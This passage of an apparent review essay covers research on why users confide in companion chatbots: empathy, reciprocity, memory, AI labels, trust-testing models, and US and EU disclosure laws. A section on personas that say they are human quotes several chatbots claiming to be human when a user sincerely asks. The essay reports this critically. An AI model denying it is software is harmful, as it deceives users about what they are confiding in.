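Sympathy might work better than disclosure, given how well people spoke of Zhan and colleagues' reciprocal chatbot. Sadoukri (2025) tested sympathy in *The Impact of Empathetic Language on Willingness to Disclose* by giving 114 people the same eight questions in neutral or empathetic wording. The neutral chatbot asked how lonely the person felt, while the empathetic one first said that loneliness affects almost everyone and is nothing to be ashamed of. The empathetic chatbot also responded to people's ratings, for example by reassuring those who did not want to answer.

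People rated the empathetic chatbot's empathy at 3.68 out of 5 and the neutral one's at 2.68, a very large difference, but their willingness to disclose was almost the same, at 3.19 and 3.17 respectively. The best predictor of willingness was how ready people were before the conversation to share information about their mental health with a chatbot.

This null result makes a large effect of sympathy on willingness unlikely, at least in a session of five to eight minutes, though a small one remains possible. The published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference of roughly −0.28 to 0.32 points. However, participants only chose ratings from a scale, and a kind sentence may matter more to someone who has just typed out something painful and is waiting for the reply.

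In *Talking Like a Human*, Kumar (2025) gave one chatbot an informal style with humour, emojis, small talk and typing delays, and adapted its replies to participants' ratings. A formal chatbot asked the same questions. Average willingness was 3.69 with the human-like chatbot and 2.83 with the formal one. The study had only 30 participants, but Kumar had calculated that the design needed 204. The difference also missed the stricter significance threshold Kumar had set to allow for testing several hypotheses. If the difference is real, any of the human-like chatbot's features could have caused it.

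Jiang, Yeo and colleagues (2026) provide a better test of adding support to questions in *Scaffolded Vulnerability*, where a chatbot guided conversations between 36 pairs of romantic partners. One group got only the chatbot's questions, a second also got its support, and a third got both, plus prompts that helped the partners respond to each other. Both supported groups made deeper disclosures than the group with questions alone.

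Unlike the Delft theses, this provides evidence about the depth of what people actually said, and it suggests that asking questions is not the only thing that leads people to reveal more. But the couples were confiding in each other rather than in the chatbot. The chatbot's support also included follow-ups that invited reflection, so some of the benefit may have come from more asking. Closeness increased only in the group whose partners were helped to respond to each other, roughly as Reis and Shaver would have predicted.

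### Crossing support with disclosure

To find out whether disclosure and support depend on each other, an experimenter has to test each alone and both together, as Meng and Dai did in *Emotional Support from AI Chatbots* (2021). They also included partners who offered neither, and gave some people a human partner instead of a chatbot.

Self-disclosure added to the benefit of support, but on its own it did harm, at least when it came from a chatbot. People whose chatbot only talked about itself felt less relief from stress than people whose chatbot did not respond to their stress at all. For example, if a user admits to dreading Friday's review and the chatbot replies only that it once had a dreadful review, it has turned the conversation to itself. If it first acknowledges the user's dread, the same story can show that it has understood.

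This may explain some of the disagreement among the other experiments, because "the chatbot disclosed something" can describe either kind of reply. But Meng and Dai measured stress and worry, which are not among the four outcomes, and how much better users feel may not match how much they reveal.

| Experiment | People | What varied | What researchers measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
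| Zhan and colleagues | 502 | Asking, help, and a bundle of support and stories | Amount, truthfulness, comfort | Direct and benefit-first chatbots got the most details; the reciprocal one got fewer false answers |
| *You Go First* | 86 | Self-disclosure | Friendship, trust, perceived empathy | No difference in friendship; more trust and perceived empathy with disclosure |
| *I’m Hurt Too* | 21 | Level of self-disclosure | Interviews on trust, intimacy, enjoyment and relief | Trust came through empathy and acknowledgement; intimacy was difficult |
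| Shan | 94 | Self-disclosure | Willingness, trust and comfort | No difference during the chat; a fall after the emotional version |
| Sadoukri | 114 | Sympathetic wording | Willingness | No difference |
| Kumar | 30 | Human-like style | Willingness | Higher with human-like style, but not significant |
| *Scaffolded Vulnerability* | 72 | Support added to questions | Depth, closeness | Deeper disclosure between partners with support |
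| *Emotional Support from AI Chatbots* | Not comparable: human and chatbot partners | Support and self-disclosure | Stress and worry | Disclosure helped alongside support; alone, it reduced stress less than no response |

None of the experiments in the table that varied a chatbot's disclosures about itself reports how much people told the chatbot or how private those disclosures were. The best evidence on both is still the film experiment by Liang and colleagues and the three-week experiment by Lee and colleagues. The evidence that asking questions gets users to reveal more is much stronger. Support seems more likely to make users truthful and comfortable, though Zhan and colleagues tested it only in combination with other features. A decisive experiment would test eight versions of Nell, with her question, her sympathy and her story each switched on or off, and record what users told each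 version over more than one conversation.

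## Whether users confide in a chatbot by stages

A single conversation can show what makes users answer a personal question, but not whether they open up in the same order as people do with each other. Social penetration theory, applied to companion chatbots, predicts that over weeks or months a new user will first raise more subjects, then more private ones. It also predicts that closeness and disclosure will increase each other, with each confidence that goes well making the next one easier.

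Instead of confiding by stages, users might reveal their worst fears on the first evening, as some people do to strangers on trains. They might also confide less as the novelty wears off, or feel closer every week without telling the chatbot anything more private.

Averages can hide these differences. Suppose five users each make only shallow disclosures, scored 1, until they suddenly confide something scored 3 and continue at that depth. If a different user makes this jump on each of five days, the group's average rises steadily from 1.4 to 3.0, although nobody opened up gradually. *Can We Be Friends with GPT?* (2024), a student thesis, raises a related problem. It finds that laboratory studies of groups and studies of individual users contradict each other, and it follows 11 people as separate cases.

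### Early studies with Replika and Mitsuku

For *My Chatbot Companion*, Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues (2021) interviewed 18 people who already had an established relationship with Replika. Disclosure depended on trust and brought users closer to the chatbot, much as social penetration theory predicts. But users also began sharing feelings and opinions quickly, and some recalled confiding deeply near the start. They were looking back on a relationship that had lasted, so they may have remembered its beginning as tidier or more intense than it was. The study didn't include people who had tried Replika and given up.

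The researchers then interviewed 25 new users over 12 weeks for *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships*. They found that most relationships formed gradually, though with a lot of variation. Some participants described a "honeymoon period" of frequent, intense conversation, after which they talked to Replika less often.

*A Longitudinal Study of Self-Disclosure in Human–Chatbot Relationships* (2023) examined disclosure itself, using regular questionnaires from 28 new users over 12 weeks. Users talked about everything from emotional problems to everyday activities, but the range could narrow as the relationship matured. The depth of their disclosure developed in at least four ways, depending on the benefits and drawbacks they saw in confiding. This sample overlapped with the interview sample, according to Skjuve's doctoral thesis, *A Qualitative Exploration of Human–Chatbot Relationship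 Development* (2025), so these results don't independently confirm the interviews.

The narrowing fits poorly with the theory, which predicts that breadth grows as people become closer. It might mean that the relationship was fading, or just that users had found the few subjects they liked discussing with Replika. Depth was hard to judge from outside because some users found conversations about daily activities, or even play and fantasy, intimate. A coder might give a low score to an account of somebody's lunch without realizing that the person has nobody else to tell.

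The best-known study to find a decline is Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis's three-week project with the chatbot Mitsuku. Its participants were mostly students, according to Tilburg University. Smith and colleagues' summary of the questionnaire results says that self-disclosure, attraction to the chatbot and the perceived quality of the conversations all fell. But when Croes and colleagues later coded a sample of the same conversations, they found no significant change in how much people disclosed. The decline is therefore better established for people's impressions than for what they typed, and neither result suggests that disclosure gradually deepened.

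In a two-week study of new Replika users, the average conversation shrank from 20 minutes on the first day to about 10 from the third day on. Smith and colleagues, who also describe this study, suggest that a chatbot's novelty soon wears off and users begin to find it predictable. The participants may also have had little need for a companion.

A decline in disclosure can fit social penetration theory, in which each step depends on how rewarding the last one was. If a chatbot keeps giving dull replies, a sensible user stops confiding in it. Deep disclosure on the first evening is harder to reconcile with the theory, because the user has not yet seen how the chatbot responds to less personal disclosures.

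### Four weeks with a new chatbot

Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, tested whether people who already had a companion chatbot would develop a similar relationship with a new one. They first surveyed 303 users of Replika or Character.ai about their companions. They then invited those whose chat records covered more than a month to talk to "Study Bot" once a week for four weeks. The bot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and had no persona beyond a short instruction to be an AI companion that listened and responded. From the second week, it could draw on its earlier conversations with the person.

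After each session, participants rated Study Bot on the same questions they had answered about their own companion. The table shows how much lower Study Bot scored, mostly on seven-point scales.

| Rating | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of disclosure | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Amount of disclosure | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Engagement | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
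| Perceived intelligence | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

Most ratings got worse in the second week and then recovered. A study that stopped after two sessions would have reported another decline. Study Bot's memory can't have been an immediate success, because the ratings dropped in the same week that the bot began to use earlier conversations.

The pattern for disclosure is closer to what social penetration theory predicts. From the start, people said they told Study Bot almost as much as they told their own companion, but what they told it was less private, and the gap in privacy shrank mainly in the last two weeks. Hwang and colleagues' table of trends labels depth as having "diverged over time", but the estimates beside the label show it converging. This is only loosely a case of breadth coming before depth, because someone can disclose a large amount about a single subject.

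Only 84 of the 110 people who completed the first week completed the fourth, and the less engaged were more likely to leave, which alone could shrink the average gap. If the published gaps are treated as simple averages, the 26 who left would have needed a first-week gap of about 2.3 points to account for the whole change in depth, compared with 0.54 for those who stayed. A difference that large seems unlikely, so dropout probably explains only part of the change.

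These participants also had experience with companion chatbots. Their ratings of their own companion strongly predicted their ratings of Study Bot, even though nobody had designed it to resemble that companion. They brought habits from one chatbot to another, much as someone who has been in therapy may open up sooner to a new therapist. Some things didn't fully carry over, including the depth of their disclosures, which suggests that even experienced users hold something back from a new chatbot.

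The survey also gave some evidence on whether closeness leads to disclosure or the reverse. Hwang and colleagues compared statistical models in which the sense of a relationship came before engagement and disclosure with models in the opposite order. About half of the links that were significant in the first order disappeared in the second. But because everyone answered all the questions at once, the comparison can only show which order fits the correlations better. It can't establish which came first. When the researchers considered several factors together, engagement predicted attachment more consistently than disclosure did. People may become attached to a chatbot by talking to it regularly, without ever telling it anything very private.

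### Five days with and without memory

Akbulut and colleagues had a much larger sample, and they analysed only people who completed all five daily sessions, so a change in who took part can't explain their results. The number of disclosures rose by about 0.16 per session when their chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations, and by about 0.25 when it remembered them. That comes to roughly 0.6 and 1.0 more disclosures on the fifth day than on the first, compared with an average of about three per session.

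Closeness also rose, by 0.15 points per session, at about the same rate with all three versions of the chatbot. Closeness and disclosure rose together, as social penetration theory predicts, but Akbulut and colleagues do not claim that either caused the other. To find out, researchers would have to test whether people who felt unusually close one day disclosed more the next, after allowing for what they had disclosed on the first day, and then run the same test in the other direction. If closeness and disclosure each increase the other, both tests should find an effect.

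The topics could also explain the rise. The first on the list asked people to design a "blueprint" for a future relationship from their ideals, which they could do without mentioning anything that had happened to them. Another was repairing a strained relationship, which is hard to discuss without mentioning a real person. The count would also have given a favourite food the same weight as a family quarrel. The rise in people's own ratings of depth and intimacy could be due to the topics as well.

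After the first session, people were less inclined to follow advice from either personalised version of the chatbot than from the ordinary one. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the two personalised versions shared instructions that the ordinary one lacked, and these may have caused the difference. They also suggest that a chatbot may feel intrusive if it seems to know about someone before building any rapport. This explanation fits poorly with the version with memory, which had nothing to remember in the first session. Its advice was still almost as unwelcome as that of the version with survey answers.

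By the end, participants had also become more accepting of people sharing intimate information with AI systems in general. Agreement rose by 0.74 points, with no reliable difference between versions. Participants may have been getting used to confiding in machines rather than getting to know a particular one. The two are difficult to separate because a user remembers how the last conversation went even when the chatbot does not. Under social penetration theory, that memory is enough for the user to decide whether to risk disclosing more.

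### Whether memory and newer models have ended the decline

Participants in recent studies did not show the steady fall that Croes and Antheunis found with Mitsuku. Mitsuku relied largely on hand-written rules, and a language model can follow a conversation far better, but it is too early to credit the models because the studies also differed in other ways. Akbulut and colleagues supplied new topics every day and paid a bonus to people who finished. Hwang and colleagues recruited people who already liked companion chatbots. Either choice could keep people interested in a mediocre program, and neither team compared an old model with a new one.

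Memory is easier to assess because Akbulut and colleagues assigned it at random, and they found that it was not necessary for an increase over five days. They also describe a 2025 trial by Hannah Kirk and colleagues, in which access to earlier conversations made people see a chatbot more as a friend than a tool but did not make it more appealing. Memory may matter more over months, because users would find it hard to take a companion seriously if it forgot something as important as their divorce. The longest of the recent studies lasted four weeks, and Hwang and colleagues' participants had only four conversations in that time.

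The evidence best supports a modest version of the gradual account. Many users confide more over time if they keep finding the conversations worthwhile, but some share intimate things from the start and others lose interest. Disclosure also follows a much looser order than in the onion model, where people reveal themselves layer by layer.

### A stranger or a companion

If users open up by stages because they are building a relationship, the order of topics should matter more with a chatbot that promises a relationship than with one that does not. Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) came close to testing this in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*. They randomly assigned 127 Americans to one of two chatbots for two short conversations about a day apart. One chatbot introduced itself as a "friendly stranger" that would not remember what they shared.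 The other called itself a "friendly companion" that would remember it and get to know them, and it displayed the first conversation above the second.

Both chatbots asked the same questions. One conversation had factual questions, about subjects such as music, sport and cooking, and the other had emotional questions about loneliness and broken relationships. Half the participants had the emotional conversation first.

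People who had the emotional conversation first were more comfortable with the stranger (5.92 out of 7) than with the companion (5.20). Among people who had it second, after a day of easy questions, the ratings were 6.04 and 5.87, which did not differ reliably. This group preferred the companion in other respects. After the emotional conversation, for example, they rated their enjoyment at 5.70 with the companion and 4.77 with the stranger.

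Participants' comments fit this pattern. One who talked to the companion said that starting with books and music made it easier to open up, and thought they might have held back if the emotional questions had come first. Another, who talked to the stranger, wrote, "It wouldn't remember anything so I YOLO'd and shared personal info".

So people may want to take things slowly with a chatbot that says it will stay, and feel less need to with one that says it will forget. However, the comfort gap was 0.72 points when the emotional questions came first and 0.17 when they came second, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that chance could easily explain the difference between those two gaps. Cox and colleagues would need a larger sample to show that the order mattered.

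They also measured how people felt about disclosing, not what they disclosed. People wrote slightly more to the stranger about emotional subjects, averaging 86 words against 73, but this difference was not reliable either. The companion never revealed anything about itself, and some participants wished it had. Users of commercial companions usually get a persona with stories to tell, and more than a few minutes to get used to it.

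### Small confidences as tests of trust

Confiding gradually makes sense because people can see how a listener treats a small disclosure before they risk a larger one. Economists have studied the same problem in business partnerships. Joel Watson, in *Starting Small and Commitment*, models two partners who each doubt the other's intentions. They set the stakes together, and each separately decides whether to cooperate or betray the other. The partners generally start with low stakes and raise them over time. Those who would betray reveal themselves quickly, and two well-meaning partners can cooperate no matter how pessimistic they were at first.

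A small first step can also test ability. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) describes firms that place a trial order with a supplier in a developing country to find out whether it could handle a large project. Ruth wants to know whether Owen is able to respond tactfully and whether he is willing to keep a secret, and a minor confidence can show her both.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ruth gains 4 from telling Owen about her brother's seizure if he keeps it private and loses 10 if he repeats it. She should tell him only if she is more than about 71 per cent sure he will keep it private, the point at which the expected gain and loss are equal. At first she is 60 per cent sure, so she tells him something minor and waits to see whether anyone else on the course mentions it.

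A trustworthy Owen would certainly keep quiet. How much Ruth learns from his silence depends on how likely an untrustworthy Owen would be to do the same.

| Chance that an untrustworthy listener passes each test | How sure Ruth is after one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.0% | 85.7% |
| 90% | 62.5% | 64.9% |
| 100% | 60.0% | 60.0% |

In the first row, sharing one small secret is enough to justify sharing the large one. The second row might describe a gossip who keeps minor secrets in the hope of hearing a better one. Sharing gradually more sensitive secrets helps against such a person, who may not care enough about the friendship to wait. In the last row, the test is useless however often she repeats it, because a good listener and a bad one would behave the same way.

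### What the test measures with a chatbot

Suppose a user tells Nell about a small embarrassment at work. Nell replies kindly, remembers it the next day and doesn't tease the user about it. The user has learned something about the persona's tact, and can reasonably expect a kind reply to a more painful story. But Nell would probably reply the same way whether the operator deleted the conversation that night or kept it for ten years. The exchange therefore belongs in the last row of the table as a test of the operator.

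This is an inference from the models of trust, not a result from any of the chatbot studies. Owen both hears a secret and decides whether to keep it, so how he treats a small one is evidence of how he will treat a large one. A chatbot's considerate replies, however many, are evidence only about the language model and its instructions, so the user learns almost nothing from them about who can read the conversation.

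In Cox and colleagues' experiment, for example, the "stranger" chatbot told people that it would not remember them, but the researchers logged every message from both groups for debugging and word counts. They did not inspect what people had written, and there is no sign that anyone was harmed. But participants could not have learned from the conversation that their messages had been kept. One felt able to be honest because they believed their thoughts were "not collected and saved".

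Users may sometimes learn about an operator by confiding in its chatbot. Someone who mentions a pregnancy and immediately starts seeing advertisements for prams has reason to be suspicious. But such evidence is unreliable, since the advertisements could have another cause and users would not notice many uses of their data. An operator can also change its practices after a user has confided everything, even if the persona still talks the same way.

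Users can investigate the operator in other ways, such as reading its policies or looking up its record. Some participants who talked to Cox and colleagues' companion distinguished the chatbot from its operator. One thought it was "getting friendly but it's just harvesting some info". Another avoided giving names or anything identifiable, which protects a user in a way that starting with small confidences does not.

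Confiding slowly still has some benefits. A user who gives up after a week will have disclosed less, and one who gets a cold reply to a small worry can stop before confiding something more serious. But a user who reveals a painful secret after two careful months knows little more about what the operator will do with it than one who typed it on the first evening. The careful user may well feel safer, because with a person those two months would have been a good reason for trust.

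## Whether it matters that users know the partner is software

The three views lead to different predictions about a user who knows that Nell is a program. If people return confidences out of habit, knowing this should change little about what they reveal. If they open up because nobody will judge them, they should reveal more. If they care whether the partner has something true to tell, they should reveal less.

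Researchers test this by changing what they tell people about the partner while keeping the partner the same. Gratch and colleagues did so with Ellie, the virtual health interviewer, and others have since done it with conversations closer to friendship.

### Two experiments with prewritten answers

Kleinert and colleagues ran the most informative of these tests in 2024, with 492 students recruited in Germany. Each student did a 15-minute text version of the Fast Friends procedure, which made strangers feel close in the 1990s by having them take turns answering questions. For each of eight questions, the student typed an answer and then read the partner's. Some students got intimate questions, such as one about their most treasured memory, and others got small talk.

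Kleinert and colleagues had collected all the partners' answers beforehand, some from people and some from PaLM 2, a Google language model, so no participant had a live partner. The human answers came from three men and three women, picked at random from 20 people who had answered the questions in a laboratory. To get the model's answers, the researchers told it in one sentence to invent six students and answer for them. To make the exchange seem live, the software sometimes kept participants waiting a few seconds, as if the partner were still typing. Both kinds of partner had the same invented names, home towns and subjects of study.

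All 322 participants in the first experiment thought they were talking to another person. Afterwards they chose one of nine pictures of overlapping circles to show how close they felt.

| Who wrote the partner's answers | Closeness after small talk | Closeness after intimate questions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.33 | 3.85 |
| Language model | 3.82 | 4.48 |

After intimate questions, participants felt closer to the model's invented students than to the real people, by a modest margin of about 0.36 standard deviations. After small talk, they felt closer to the real people, but that difference could be chance.

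The model's intimate answers also contained more self-disclosure than the people's, scoring 38.0 against 32.3. Kleinert and colleagues measured this with software that counts words about the self, emotions and social life, relative to the length of the text. The researchers suggest that people hold back because a listener might respond badly or misuse what they hear, whereas a model faces no such risk. The same lack of risk makes a chatbot's disclosures worthless as a sign of trust, but readers who think a person wrote the answers have no reason to discount them.

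The people who supplied the human answers had reasons to be cautious, though, and might have told a friend more. They knew that someone in the same room would read what they wrote, and the researchers had asked them to answer each question within 90 seconds.

### Disclosure without a response

The partner's answers were written in advance, so the design tests disclosure without responsiveness. If a participant wrote that her most treasured memory was of a father who had since died, the partner's next message was still about its own treasured memory.

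Participants' ratings of closeness still rose over the intimate exchange, by 1.33 points with the model's answers and by 1.07 with answers written by people. But they also rose by about one point during small talk, so intimate disclosure wasn't necessary for the increase. Every participant both wrote and read answers, so the experiment can't show how much of the rise came from reading the partner's disclosures.

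Intimate talk also had no reliable overall advantage over small talk, with average closeness of 4.17 against 4.06. This is surprising because the procedure was designed around intimate questions. One possible reason is that the partner did not respond to what participants disclosed. Someone who mentions a dead father may feel snubbed if the partner ignores it, while someone who mentions last Halloween loses little. Another possible reason is that the session was a third as long as the original. Kleinert and colleagues did not test either explanation.

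### How much the participants returned

Participants disclosed slightly more when they were reading the model's answers, scoring 34.8 against 33.3 on the same word-count measure. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Participants wrote about 198 words in total, so it amounts to roughly three more of the words the software counts.

The partner's disclosure and the participant's correlated at 0.18, so one accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in the other. Kleinert and colleagues interpret this as reciprocity. It may be, but participants always answered a question before seeing the partner's answer to it, so the partner could influence only their later answers. People also pick up each other's phrasing, so a few more uses of "I" or "friend" could come from imitating the partner's style without revealing anything more private.

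A word count is a poor guide to how deep a disclosure is. "I am happy when my friends and family talk" is full of words that the word-counting software counts, while "The biopsy found a second tumour" has hardly any.

It is also uncertain why participants felt close to their partners. They felt closer to partners who disclosed more (a correlation of 0.24), but there were only twelve sets of intimate answers, six from people and six from the model. If the model's answers were also warmer or better written, either quality could have produced the same correlation. Participants' own disclosure was not reliably related to how close they felt, contrary to the paper's discussion section.

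PaLM 2 was already outdated when the paper came out in January 2026, and Kleinert and colleagues think newer models might do better. Each participant had only one conversation, so the study doesn't show whether the closeness would last through a second.

### What an AI label changed

For the second experiment, Kleinert and colleagues recruited 170 more students and told them that their partner was an AI. Some read the model's answers and others read the real people's. The researchers compared these students with the 164 from the first experiment who had answered intimate questions and believed their partner was human.

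Closeness averaged 3.72 with the AI label and 4.17 with the human one, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Both groups read the same sets of answers, so the difference must come from the label and how people behaved because of it.

About 0.27 of this 0.45-point gap existed before the main questions began, when participants knew only the partner's label, name, age, home town and subject. Ratings then rose by 1.03 points under the AI label and 1.21 under the human one, and subtracting these gains from the final averages gives starting averages of about 2.69 and 2.96. Once the questions began, participants warmed to a supposed AI almost as quickly as to a supposed person. This fits the two-step model, in which reflection dampens an automatic social reaction.

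People also wrote less to a partner labelled AI, averaging 182 words against 198. Kleinert and colleagues take this to mean that people were less motivated when they saw the AI label. But the self-disclosure score was 34.1 under both labels, so the label made people write slightly less without changing their proportion of personal words.

The paper's title says that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". The paper's averages imply that closeness was about 3.7 for AI and human answers alike when they were labelled as AI, which would mean the model lost its advantage. But the statistical test of whether the advantage depended on the label was inconclusive (p = 0.155), so the title states a reasonable guess too firmly.

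### When the partner can reply

Annabell Ho, Adam Miner and Jeff Hancock got a different result in 2018 with a partner who could respond. Participants talked about either their feelings on something that worried them or their schedule for the day. All of them talked to a human, but the researchers told some that their partner was a chatbot. They used a human because chatbots of the time could not give good, specific replies to an emotional disclosure, as Ho explains in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*.

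People who talked about their feelings felt better, more understood and warmer towards the partner than people who described their day. The benefit was the same, and people disclosed just as much, whether they were told the partner was a chatbot or a person. Ho attributes this to people responding to computers instinctively, as they do to one another.

The study had only 98 participants, according to *Replika in the Metaverse*. If about half were assigned to each label, it could reliably detect only differences of more than about 0.57 standard deviations. The label effects Kleinert and colleagues found were less than half as large, so Ho and colleagues could easily have missed effects of that size, and the two studies do not really conflict. A good reply may also make the label matter less, since it gives people a better basis for judging the partner.

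Smith and colleagues describe another experiment that supports that possibility. People who shared good news with a partner they knew to be a chatbot felt about as connected as people who shared it with a human. When the researchers varied how supportive the partner was, participants preferred a supportive conversation with ChatGPT to an unsupportive one with a person.

In *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that people's disclosure depended on whether they were told their partner was a human or a chatbot. Each of the 22 participants had two short conversations about subjects such as work, health and social life. One partner was introduced as "Sam", a human research assistant, and the other as "Chatbot D12", but both were the same chatbot following the same script. People wrote more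 to Sam and found Sam more comforting, but they expressed stronger emotions to D12 and thought it was friendlier.

The abstract describes participants as falsely believing that one partner was human. Yet *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) reports that most suspected both were chatbots. Guy Laban, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the introduction alone was enough to make people more sociable. That may be right, but it makes the experiment a weak test of whether belief matters. "Sam" is a friendlier name than "Chatbot D12", and people who meet both in one sitting may guess what the researchers are comparing and behave accordingly.

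| Study | What people were told | Who or what replied | Effect of the human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinert and colleagues | Human or AI | Prewritten answers by people or a model | More closeness, longer answers, same self-disclosure score |
| Ho, Miner and Hancock | Human or chatbot | A live person | No difference found in disclosure or benefit |
| Warren-Smith and colleagues | "Sam" or "Chatbot D12" | One scripted chatbot | Longer answers and more comfort, but less emotional answers |
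| Gratch and colleagues | Human-operated or automated | Ellie, run by a person or software | More fear of judgement |

The last row seems to conflict with the first and third, but the "human" had a different role there. Participants in Kleinert and colleagues' study expected a fellow student who was answering the same questions, while those in Gratch and colleagues' study expected an unseen operator to watch them answer questions about their symptoms. People welcome being told that a human is present if they expect company, but not if they expect to be observed.

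### The mind that users imagine

A label affects people partly by changing what sort of mind they think they are talking to. Psychologists often divide this impression into agency, the capacity to plan and act, and experience, the capacity to feel. Participants in Warren-Smith and colleagues' study credited Sam with more of both than D12, although the two ran on the same script.

Believing that a partner has a mind can encourage people to confide, because only a mind can understand a confession, but it can also discourage them, because a mind can think less of them for it. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs*, a 2025 workshop paper on conversational programs, collects several results that show the discouraging effect. It reports that Matthew Pickard and Catherine Roster found people more likely to disclose shame to a bodiless voice than to an animated character or a human interviewer.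 Another team found people more willing to tell things to an "algorithm" than to a person or an "AI assistant".

People's existing beliefs about machines also matter. S. Shyam Sundar and Jinyoung Kim use the term "machine heuristic" for the belief that machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans. The more strongly people held this belief, the more likely they were to give personal information to a conversational program. An AI label reassures these people whether or not the company deserves their trust.

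Low expectations may even make support from a chatbot more effective. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) argue that people expect AI to feel little, and that after a minor upset this low expectation can improve both their well-being and their opinion of the support. A user who expects an impersonal reply may be pleased by a kind sentence that would seem ordinary from a friend.

What a chatbot says can counteract a label identifying it as software. PsyPost describes an experiment in which people credited a warm chatbot with a greater capacity for emotion than a neutral one, and felt closer to it. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* explains why self-disclosure might have a similar effect. People can't see another person's inner life, so they infer it largely from what that person reveals. When Nell says she was sick with nerves, she gives users the kind of evidence from which people normally conclude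 that somebody has feelings, even if a notice above the conversation says "AI".

### Knowing and feeling attached

Long-term users rarely mistake a companion chatbot for a person. Smith and colleagues describe a "dual consciousness" in which users know the chatbot is a program and still feel attached to it. Someone can cry when a relationship with Nell ends and, in the same conversation, explain how a language model works.

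One interpretation is that users know the partner is software but seldom think about it. Smith and colleagues write that users suppress their awareness of a chatbot's limitations, which makes a nonsensical or scripted reply especially jarring. If the chatbot Nell asks the name of a sister whom the user has mentioned every day for a month, the user is reminded that Nell is software.

The other is that users are engaging in make-believe. *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters* discusses Paula Sweeney's proposal that people treat a chatbot both as a technological object and as a fictional character. On this account, they can be detached about the object while feeling love or resentment towards the character, and they are ambivalent because the two attitudes conflict. One user in that study, Tim, described his companion ironically, which suggests he did not mean every statement about it literally.

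These accounts predict different reactions to a reminder that the partner is software. If users push that knowledge out of mind, a reminder should bring it back and might weaken the attachment for a while. If they are knowingly taking part in a fiction, a reminder should only interrupt it. Both accounts could be true of the same person at different times. None of the four label experiments tests this, because each used people who had just met the partner.

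### Personas that say they are human

Users find it harder to know that the partner is software when the persona denies it. In November 2026 Andelka Phillips, a law lecturer at the University of Leicester, asked chatbots on several services whether they were human. Phillips quotes their replies in *The Ticker Tape*.

Of the chatbots Phillips questioned, only Pi answered plainly that it was an AI. On Character.AI, one persona said it was human and asked why Phillips wanted to know. Another, playing Oscar Wilde, replied, "I am quite human, I assure you". One persona on Nastia described itself as "fully flesh and blood", while another said it was not quite human. Kindroid's chatbot said it was mostly human and had been born human, but that time travel complicated the matter. A chatbot on Nomi said it "definitely" thought it was human. When Phillips then asked whether anyone on the platform was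 an AI, it said it knew it was a Nomi but could not tell whether it was truly an AI.

These replies are examples, not a survey of the industry, and some are harmless in context. Anyone who opens a conversation with Oscar Wilde, who died in 1900, knows that the replies don't come from him. A service may also contradict the persona in a notice beside the conversation. The Nastia persona that claimed to be flesh and blood is more troubling, because it gave an ordinary answer to an apparently sincere question and then suggested that Phillips had been talking to "sketchy characters".

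A companion chatbot can claim to be human without anyone having planned to deceive users. If a language model is told to play a woman who grew up by the sea, it will tend to stay in character and say yes when a user asks whether it is human. The operator can prevent this by instructing the model to answer that question truthfully, or by having other software step in when a user asks it.

Operators have some reason to be vague about whether the partner is software. In Kleinert and colleagues' experiments, the model's intimate answers produced a closeness score of 4.48 when people thought a human had written them, and about 3.7 when they thought an AI had. A real service has more than 15 minutes to make up the difference honestly, but the figures suggest that it could gain closeness at the start if users didn't believe it was software.

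### Laws that require chatbots to identify themselves

Twelve American states have passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Telling users that they are dealing with AI is a common theme, but the laws differ in which products they cover and what they require.

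New York's first companion law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to notify users that they are not communicating with a human. Operators must give this notice at the start of a conversation, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the conversation continues. California's 2025 law requires a notice only where a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, with extra reminders for users the operator knows are minors. People can sue under the Californian law themselves without waiting for a regulator (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*). The European Union's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are interacting with AI, unless it is obvious.

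The label experiments suggest that these notices will change behaviour less than their supporters may hope. People given an honest label felt somewhat less close to their partner and wrote somewhat less than others did, but they still grew closer to it, and their answers were just as personal by the software's count. On embarrassing subjects, the label may reassure people and lead them to say more. Most users of an app sold as an AI companion also already know that they are talking to software. There is still a good case for the notices, because people are entitled to know what they are talking to whether or not it changes what they say.

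Repeating the notice might have more effect. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a 2026 review, argues that a single disclosure may not prevent attachment if users naturally attribute minds to fluent programs. It suggests reminders during emotionally charged exchanges. Users are most likely to have forgotten that the partner is software at those moments, but an interruption could also hurt them most then. Someone who has just described a bereavement may take "I am an AI" as a refusal to listen. Participants in the label experiments received the label once, at the beginning, so the results provide no evidence on whether later reminders help or harm.

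Legislators have begun to regulate how chatbots behave with children, as well as whether they disclose that they are software. A New York law signed in October 2026 forbids twelve chatbot behaviours with minors, including flattery and simulated emotional relationships, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that operators must remove these features or establish that the user is an adult. California's newest law is similar. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), it requires operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors. Such rules fit the evidence better than a notice alone, because the conversation keeps giving users the impression that the chatbot has a mind.

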